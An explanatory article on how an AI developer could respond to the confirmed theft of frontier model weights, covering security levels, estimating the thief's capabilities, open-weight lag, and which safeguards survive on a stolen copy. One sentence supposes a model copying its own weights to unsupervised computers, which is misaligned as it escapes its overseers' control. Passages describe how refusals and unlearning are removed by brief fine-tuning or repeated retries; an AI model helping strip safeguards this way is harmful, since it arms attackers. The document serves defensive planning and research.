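# Responding to the confirmed theft of frontier AI model weights

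## What a thief gains from model weights and what a response can still achieve

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The stakes are highest for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, because most of their developers keep the weights private and sell access instead. A developer that discovers a theft cannot undo the copying, but it can still work out what the thief can now do, change the protections that relied on secrecy, warn governments and other developers, help likely victims prepare, and search for the copy.

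### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A model's weights are numbers set by training. The developer's software starts with random numbers, has the model attempt an enormous number of tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the next attempts. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. To run the model, an operator loads the files into the memory of specialised chips, converts a user's text into numbers, and multiplies those by the weights to produce an answer one fragment at a time. A thief who steals the weights avoids having to train the model, which takes far more money and skill than running it.

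The large size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat. It is roughly the number of weights times the bytes that store each one, so a hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer has throttled outbound traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than eighteen days, during which somebody may notice it. The thief then needs about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, or about seven after compressing each weight to half a byte, which loses some quality. This is too much for a laptop, but a company that rents servers could manage it, and a state could do so more easily.

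The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers' software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API and gets answers back. A thief can inspect and change the model's internals, which is called white-box access. The thief can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to add abilities or remove its refusals.

Copying a model through its API gives an attacker much less than stealing the weights, which provides all the model's abilities at once. In this kind of copying, called distillation, the attacker collects the model's answers and trains another model on them, which transfers some of the abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts a distillation attack as successful when it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology, according to *Anthropic's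 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is.

### The safeguards that stay behind

Developers guard against misuse partly by training the model to refuse certain requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it until someone removes it. The other safeguards surround the model on the developer's servers and are not in the stolen files. Separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content, staff check who holds each account, and monitoring systems look for patterns across many requests.

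Two of Anthropic's products show how much can depend on the safeguards around a model's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, as ai.rud.is notes, but Fable 5 ships with broader blocking classifiers. Mythos 5, whose hacking ability worried Anthropic, is available only to invited organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have the model that Anthropic restricts to those organisations.

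The safeguards around a model can also fail on the developer's own machines, and one such failure shows what a developer loses when a model runs elsewhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback for training. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, called this the most serious matter in the company's August disclosures. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had access without these classifiers. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the logging of their warnings. Anthropic could still run a newer classifier on the transcripts it had retained and examine the 62 flagged ones that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. A developer cannot review a thief's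 use of a stolen model this way, because it has no transcripts from the thief's computers.

### Why a theft has no off switch

An incident involving another restricted model, Mythos Preview, shows the contrast more clearly. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Once Anthropic learned of the access, it contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to Anthropic, the contractors did not reach any weights or customer data.

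Ninety minutes is fast, and it was possible because every request still had to pass through machines that Anthropic controlled, so revoking the key ended the access. It could not undo the two weeks of access before discovery, and the contractors kept whatever answers they had collected. If they had taken the weight files, revoking the key would not have stopped them from using the model. They could have run it offline, copied it, sold it or altered it without Anthropic seeing any of this.

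Finding and deleting a copy does not undo the theft, because the developer cannot prove that no other copy exists. It has to assume that people it cannot supervise have the model's abilities. A response can still affect how long the thief has before others are prepared, and how much damage the model does once they are. Most useful measures are therefore directed at people other than the thief.

### What counts as confirmed, and the record so far

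A theft is confirmed when the developer knows which files the intruder took and that they are usable. Investigators establish this by matching access logs and outbound traffic against the size and checksums of the stored files, and by checking whether the intruder took any keys needed to decrypt them. Stealing half a model, or an encrypted model without its key, is a serious incident, but it does not give the thief a working frontier model.

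No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identified no publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A December 5, 2026 Reuters story about frontier developers' exposure to state hackers, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, also mentioned no confirmed theft.

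The public record is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The attackers best able to steal weights are also best able to hide the theft, and they have no reason to announce it. A developer that found out might keep quiet too. The Mythos Preview access lasted about two weeks, even though the people involved were contractors with a borrowed key and presumably not a foreign intelligence service.

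### Weight security at the end of 2026

The usual yardstick comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with long ties to national security work. RAND grades a developer's protection of its weights on five levels, according to the strongest attacker that the developer can probably stop, whether the attack is digital or physical:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who look for easy targets and spend modest effort on each.
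- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state hacking services.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* also quotes her remark.

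Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair objection to the exact grade, because an outside assessor cannot test whether two people really have to approve each access to the weights, or how quickly an alarm reaches someone who acts on it.

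It matters less for the broader conclusion, because Anthropic concedes the main point in its own *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. The company designed its current protections against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's makers). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets that higher bar. On RAND's scale, this looks like SL3 without protection against the more capable insiders, which is close to what two sources told the *Financial Times*.

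Anthropic lists ten controls, several of which are meant to make it harder to copy a large file. These include limits on outbound bandwidth, two-party approval for access to weights, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. As ai.rud.is points out, the public version leaves out the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This keeps useful hints from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

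Anthropic expects preventing weight theft to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing sites, and its cloud providers differ in how mature their security is. Attackers gain from more capable models faster than defences improve. And as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive compared with the legitimate ways to get a model without safeguards. Blocking abusers from the API is still worth doing, even though it shifts some of them towards theft.

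Better protection is coming, but slowly. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It has also built prototypes of environments cut off from outside networks, mostly to find out how much they reduce productivity. That work did not focus on physical security to match. Rosen describes the same trade-off, since isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting staff access would all slow model development. Anthropic says it hopes its present measures leave its weights "highly protected against most attackers", but it declines to promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. A response plan has to assume attackers outside that majority.

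### No playbook that fits

A company whose network has been breached normally contains the intrusion, removes the intruder, restores its systems and writes up the lessons. After a weight theft, it may do all of this and still face most of the harm, because the harm comes from a copy outside its network. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, found that existing incident response frameworks do not fit the theft of a model.

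The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. The rankings suggest that people in the field regard playbooks as cheap and worthwhile but not decisive. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and several authors disclose that they work for a security company that could gain business from some of the other recommendations.

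Because there is no real case, anyone planning a response also has to rely on substitute evidence, and each substitute differs from a real theft in its own way.

Leaks of less capable models, such as Meta's LLaMA, show what happens when someone publishes a copy, but a spy service would more likely keep its copy private. Defenders have longer experience with stolen hacking tools and cryptographic keys, but in those cases the owner can patch the flaw or revoke the key, and weights have no equivalent remedy. Campaigns to copy models through APIs are useful for studying detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including illicit distillation. However, those attackers obtain an imitation of the model, not the original weights.

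The security incidents of 2026 mostly concern how people gain access. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The best evidence on other questions, such as how to recognise a model after someone has altered it, comes from laboratory studies, where researchers choose the conditions and no thief is working against them.

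### The tasks, and which cannot wait

Once a developer has confirmed a theft, seven tasks follow, roughly in this order:

1. Estimate what the thief can now do, and how much danger that adds to what people could already do with other tools (the marginal risk).
2. Revise the safeguards that relied on secrecy, along with the safety argument, the developer's written case that the model's risks are acceptable.
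3. Alert governments and other developers.
4. Give defenders a head start against the abilities that the thief now has.
5. Prepare tests that identify the stolen model, even after fine-tuning.
6. Search model hubs, the sites where people publish and download weights, and get copies removed.
7. Watch the developer's own API traffic for signs of the thief.

The order reflects which steps depend on others more than when each one happens. To get a head start, defenders need at least a rough estimate of which abilities to prepare for. A search of model hubs can begin with exact copies, which a checksum will catch, but the search for altered copies has to wait for the tests.

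The estimate, the first alert and the monitoring of API traffic must all start on the first day and run at the same time. The thief may have had the weights for weeks before anyone confirmed the theft, and a government that waits for a polished estimate loses days it could have spent on its own preparations. A short early warning that lists what the developer does not yet know is better than a complete one two weeks later. API records are urgent because they expire. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. If a developer on that schedule first checks its logs six weeks after the theft, the traffic from the days around it will already have been deleted.

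## Estimating what the thief can now do

The developer has to make a first estimate within a day or two. It can draw much of the estimate from its file system, its own copy of the model and its old test results, but it will usually have to guess at the thief's identity and computing power.

### What the intruder took

Developers keep several versions of a model, so the inventory starts with which one was stolen. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no safety training, so the thief has no refusals to remove. However, it follows instructions badly and would need a good deal more training to become a useful assistant or hacking tool. The version that customers use has been trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The worst version to lose is probably a "helpful-only" one, which a developer trains to comply with every request for use in internal tests,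 because it has the finished model's abilities and no refusals to remove. OpenAI has made at least one, a version of its o3 model that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used as a comparison.

The thief's capabilities also depend on what other files they took. Inference code spreads a large model over many chips and runs it at a reasonable speed. A competent engineer could adapt free software to do this, so stealing the developer's code probably saves the thief days or weeks, or more if the model's design is unusual. Copies of the classifiers add nothing to what the stolen model can do, but they let an attacker practice evading them before attacking the developer's own service.

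Training data and training code are a more serious loss. A thief who has both could repeat the training or extend it, whereas the weight files reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer arrived at it. However, if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the weights may contain some of the developer's methods, and the thief could learn them by asking the model.

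The developer can check this inventory against the traffic logs that helped confirm the theft. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the logs show nine terabytes leaving. The excess might come from a second model or from a saved training state, which includes the records needed to resume training and is often several times as large as the weights alone. Until the developer knows which was taken, it should assume the worse of the two.

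### Who has the copy, and why

Some motives for stealing weights look weak. Selling public access to the stolen model would be a poor business, since the developer has more chips and lower costs and could usually undercut the thief. Wanting to learn the developer's methods is also a weak motive if the thief gets only the weights.

Other motives are more convincing. A thief may want to use the model without safeguards for surveillance, hacking or weapons work, or to sell the files to a government that is trying to catch up in AI. A rival laboratory may want an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research. Activists might publish the weights because they think models should be open. In an unusual case, the model may have copied its own weights to unsupervised computers, so investigators should at least check who or what started the transfer.

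*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field (such as biology), organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang meant the list for developers of open-weight models, who have to imagine their attackers before a release. It is also useful after a theft, if only because it prompts people to describe the thief in more detail than "a state actor".

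A state intelligence service would score high on all six. It has good reasons to keep the model to itself, because publishing it would end the service's exclusive use and could cause a diplomatic crisis. If it did, the harm would come from a small number of skilled people working on targets they already cared about.

A criminal group may be just as good at breaking in, but it has fewer chips and wants money soon, so it is more likely to sell the weights. After the first sale, the developer no longer knows how many parties have them or what those parties want. The buyers probably have their own computing power, since few others could use the weights.

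After a public leak, anyone can get the files, but many people can't run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes enough computing power and skill to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. They also note that one person's modified version can spread to many others. Many people could therefore use a leaked model without its refusals once one capable person removes them and one hosting company offers the modified version cheaply.

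### How much of the model the thief can run

A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs two servers. A thief with 1,000 such servers could hold about 500 copies. This model size is realistic. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, it would need three of these servers.

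The 256 gigabytes left over in each pair of servers matter as much as the number of copies, because they limit how many conversations the thief can run at once. A running model stores intermediate results for every fragment of text in each conversation, so it needs more memory as conversations get longer or more numerous. If one long hacking session takes 10 gigabytes (again an invented figure), each pair of servers can run 25 sessions at once, and the whole cluster can run 12,500.

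Lower precision makes the estimate easy to get wrong. At half a byte per weight, the weights shrink to 1 terabyte, so a copy fits on a single server and the thief can hold 1,000 copies. But each copy has only 128 gigabytes to spare, enough for 12 long sessions, so the total falls slightly, to 12,000. If the thief instead keeps one compressed copy on each pair of servers, 1,256 gigabytes are free per pair and the cluster has room for about 62,500 sessions. The real number would be lower because the speed of the chips also limits how many sessions can run at once. The number of tasks the thief can run at once is still more useful to a government than a figure like "500 copies".

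A thief with more computing power can also get the same stolen model to complete harder hacking tasks. Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they completed would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours in Lyptus's tests with a budget of two million tokens (fragments of text), and of 10.5 hours with ten million.

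A small operation could still do a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt to attack simulated computer networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that length cost roughly $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thief's costs would differ, but two rented servers could keep a couple of dozen attempts running. The cluster of 1,000 matters for a state that wants to search the world's software for flaws or run a research laboratory on the stolen model.

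### Testing the worst case

Test scores for the public version of a model understate what a thief can do with it, because the thief can train it further. The developer has the same weights, so it can estimate the thief's capabilities by fine-tuning its own copy for harm, as a capable attacker would, and measuring the result.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. The team then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own best methods. These were mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

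They first removed the refusals with an extra round of training, which brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its score on a benchmark of hard science questions. Removing refusals costs very little compared with training a model. Nor is gpt-oss a special case, since AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

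For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialised data. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the release version would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology benchmarks and did worse on the rest. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

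For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string. Training on these barely helped. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching code on their own machines, but would be conspicuous on a live network. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking skill.

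OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biology or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model reaches the biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

OpenAI's method is more useful for assessing a theft than its numbers are. gpt-oss was weaker than o3, and OpenAI wanted to know whether training could lift it over a threshold. A stolen frontier model may already be over that threshold. The hacking result is also dated. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about eleven steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network before it stalled. The comparison with OpenAI's scores of zero is rough because the networks differ, but developers have since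 worked hard to fix the kind of general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back.

The experiment was also not quite a worst case. Wallace and colleagues point out that they had limited training data and simple tools, and that further training on biological texts might have added more than reinforcement learning did. They also assumed a weaker attacker than some real ones, such as a state with its own AI laboratory, which can do everything they did and keep working for a year.

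After a theft, the developer cannot wait for a study like this. On the first day it can run its tests for dangerous abilities on a helpful-only version, if it has one. It can add specialised training over the next weeks, and should revise its estimate as results come in. Guidance from Tse and colleagues, the nearest 2026 counterpart to OpenAI's test, can help the developer interpret those results. They recommend that developers of open-weight models set more cautious warning levels than developers of closed models, because no monitoring or access controls will reduce the risk. A stolen closed model also lacks these protections, but its developer set the warning levels on the assumption that they would be in place.

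### The danger that the theft adds

None of this yet measures the marginal risk of the theft, because by late 2026 people could already do a lot without the stolen model. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone who only wants a hacking assistant that won't refuse can also download one. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave the earlier GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

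The developer has to run the stolen model and the best open-weight models on the same tests and look for tasks that only the stolen one can do. Suppose the stolen model gets through 9 of 20 simulated networks. If the best open-weight model gets through 7, the theft adds only a little to what the thief could already do. If it gets through none, nearly all of the ability is new. Ideally the developer fine-tunes both models for harmful tasks before comparing them. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the other open-weight models. A developer that fine-tuned only the stolen model would likewise overestimate how much the theft added.

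The added danger also differs between actors. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the deliberate release of weights, and the same reasoning applies to a public leak. Let q be the ability that the model would give an actor, and λ the rate per year at which that actor would otherwise build, buy or steal an adequate substitute. The expected ability that release adds t years later is q × e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the probability that the actor would still have had no substitute by then.

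Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is λ = 0.95, which means an average wait of just over a year for a substitute. After one year, release has given them about 39% of q, because they would probably have found a substitute by then anyway. Opportunists, for whom Commey takes λ to be close to zero, gain nearly all of q. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, a leak mostly empowers people who could never have stolen the weights themselves.

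The near-zero rate for opportunists is the weak point. If somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model three months later, opportunists can use that too, so the leak no longer gives them or anyone else extra ability. Commey's definition of λ includes competitors' releases, so the rate should probably be well above zero if open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones.

Marginal risk assessments can also miss a gradual buildup of risk, as Wallace and colleagues point out. A series of open-weight models, each only slightly ahead of the last, could give everyone dangerous capabilities without any single release looking like a large step. A developer that finds a small marginal risk should still report what the stolen model can do in absolute terms.

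### How long the thief stays ahead

A thief's advantage over everyone else lasts roughly until anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Three months is therefore a fair starting estimate of how long the thief's advantage in general ability will last.

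The three-month lead varies between models, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4 and ended Fable 5.1's lead after 64 days. They also overtook the older Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates had been out for 148 days, unless another open-weight model had already done so. Open-weight models improve in jumps, so a model stolen just before a jump loses its lead much sooner than one stolen just after.

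Other overall measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can handle.

At hacking, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Lyptus Research study put the lag at about 5.7 months.

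The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was less far behind closed models on hacking than it was overall. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking. The measured lag depends heavily on who chose the tests, so a developer should use a range of estimates.

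The thief's lead is the time from the theft until an open-weight model catches up, minus the time the thief needs to get started. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones start from the closed model's release. If the thief took the model two months after release, two months are subtracted from the lag. If the thief took it before release, the time remaining until release is added. The table uses a lag of three months for general ability and six to seven months for hacking, and an assumed six weeks for the thief to find servers, get the software working and train away the model's refusals.

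| Time of the theft | Ability | Months until an open-weight match | Months of lead after set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | General | 1 | None |
| Two months after release | Hacking | 4–5 | 2.5–3.5 |
| On the day of release | General | 3 | 1.5 |
| On the day of release | Hacking | 6–7 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Three months before release | General | 6 | 4.5 |
| Three months before release | Hacking | 9–10 | 7.5–8.5 |

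Theft of an unreleased model is by far the worst case. Suppose a thief copies the model on December 1, 2026, and has it running by mid-January, while the developer plans to start selling it on March 1, 2027. For those six weeks, the thief can use a model that no customer can buy, and most defenders cannot find out what it would do to their systems. An open-weight model matches its general ability around June 1 and its hacking ability in September or October. If the developer confirms the theft only on March 1, the thief has already had six weeks of that lead.

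Cancelling the release would not lengthen the lead, since developers of open-weight models would carry on. If the release is cancelled, the sensible starting date is the day any company first sells a comparable model. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, an unreleased model is further ahead of the best open-weight one than the published lags suggest, so the table adds the months before release.

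AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, for example by patching their systems. After a theft, defenders have to worry about both when the thief gets the model running and when everybody has a similar one. Once everybody has one, the thief loses its special advantage, but defenders face many more attackers.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

A lag of three months is an average over many abilities, and the thief may care about only one of them. Amazon (2026) published test results alongside its own open-weight model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable scored 72.6. Amazon was advertising a competitor to Kimi and ran most of the tests itself, but it had no obvious reason to flatter Fable. Somebody who stole Fable 5.2 would have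 gained almost nothing over downloading Kimi for free if they wanted it for routine programming, but a great deal if they wanted it for work that runs unattended for a long time, which includes serious hacking campaigns.

Public benchmarks may understate such gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards a test they can see. After a theft, the developer should give more weight to private tests and to long tasks.

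Past lags may also fail to predict the next one. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its lag figure of four to seven months did not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. A stolen model that makes a similar jump could stay ahead for much longer than the lags in the table.

The thief can also improve the model. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that brief specialised training adds little hacking ability to a model that has already had plenty of general training. This is somewhat reassuring if the thief is a criminal group, but less so if it is a state laboratory, which could combine the stolen model with its own methods and data and would have a reason to keep working on it.

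Using the model for AI research is even harder to fit into the estimate. If it makes a rival laboratory's research 1.5 times as fast, the laboratory does 6.75 months' worth of work during a lead of 4.5 months, a gain of 2.25 months. If it makes research five times as fast, the gain is 18 months. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and a thief with few chips would gain much less, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. But any gain remains after an open-weight model catches up, as do the passwords and unpublished software flaws that the thief has collected by then.

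A developer can also overestimate what the thief can do if it tests the model with its own software and chips. The thief may lack the tools that let the model work unattended, or may have to compress the model so heavily that it gets noticeably worse. For a first warning, overestimating is probably better than underestimating.

### One holder, or everyone

A developer could skip much of this work and treat every theft as if the weights were already public. There are good reasons to do this. The developer cannot confirm that only one copy exists, and it may be wrong about who the thief is. An intelligence service can have the weights stolen from it in turn, and a criminal group may sell them to anyone. Planning for the worst also saves time otherwise spent arguing about attribution.

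The argument for treating a hoarding state as a narrower problem depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models. Once they catch up, a leak adds little, so the copy only has to stay private until then. If the chance of a leak is 3% each month, it is about 17% over six months and about 24% over nine, which is closer to the lead an unreleased model would have. The 3% is made up, and the chance would be higher with a careless holder. But unless the true figure is several times higher, the most likely outcome is that one state uses the model quietly for a while and the general public never gets it.

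Full proliferation is the right assumption for the developer's own safety argument. A one-in-six chance is far too high to ignore, and any ability the thief has gained counts as a proliferated capability because it is already beyond the developer's supervision. The narrower view is more useful for deciding whom to warn first. If the evidence points to a foreign intelligence service, government networks, defence suppliers and telephone companies need detailed help before the average business does. Treating everyone as equally exposed would spread the few available experts across all of them.

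Assuming full proliferation is also risky because acting on that assumption can cause it. A developer that believes its weights are effectively public may relax its own controls, or even publish the weights so that defenders can use them. Broad release is the better policy under some conditions in Commey's model. But if only one state has the copy, publishing the weights gives opportunists an ability that the theft had not given them, and the developer cannot take it back. Before relaxing controls or publishing the weights, the developer should have positive evidence that the copy has spread, such as an offer for sale or a second, unrelated group using it.

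## Revising safeguards that relied on secrecy

After a theft, the developer has to deal with both the thief's copy, which it cannot control, and its own service, which runs the same weights and still has customers. The copy comes first, because how much of the developer's safety argument still holds depends on which safeguards continue to work on that copy.

### What survives on the copy

| Safeguard | On the stolen copy | What the developer should assume |
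|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, account checks, monitoring, bans | Missing | They do nothing against the thief |
| Refusals, and knowledge suppressed after training | Present until someone trains them away | A capable thief removes them within days |
| Dangerous material kept out of the training data | The model still lacks the knowledge | A delay that depends on the thief's data and skill |

OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss showed how easily further training removes refusals. Unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose some of its knowledge, is similarly easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently reverse such techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps (adjustments of the weights) or fewer. Unlearning probably leaves the knowledge in the model and only makes it harder to reach.

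If the developer filters documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data, the model never learns from them, and a thief who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist about dual-use biology. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the team saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

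The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models with safeguards added after training. The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Guessing strategies can easily inflate scores on such tests (always choosing the longest answer scores 46%), so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

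The team also tested a gap in filtering by giving a filtered model a passage containing the answer, and the model used it well. A thief who connects the model to a library of papers may therefore not need to retrain it. None of the defences the team tried, alone or combined, withstood further training together with supplied passages.

Ten thousand steps is also a small amount of computing, since the team's fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain. The dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

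Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences, with up to 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses. But the missing sequences were easy to get, and further training on them restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. Filtering can also remove less than intended. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2, a biology model with filtered training data, still held information that helped predict how virulent a virus is.

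Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They attacked the same published models and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish, or even reverse, depending on how the attacker set up the run. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. That conclusion seems too strong given only three 293-step runs per setting, but the results do mean a developer cannot treat filtering as a guarantee.

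Newer methods do better, at least in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

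Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also pushed the model to do worse on some of the removed medical documents at regular intervals during training. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. But this was only 2.1 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's training text.

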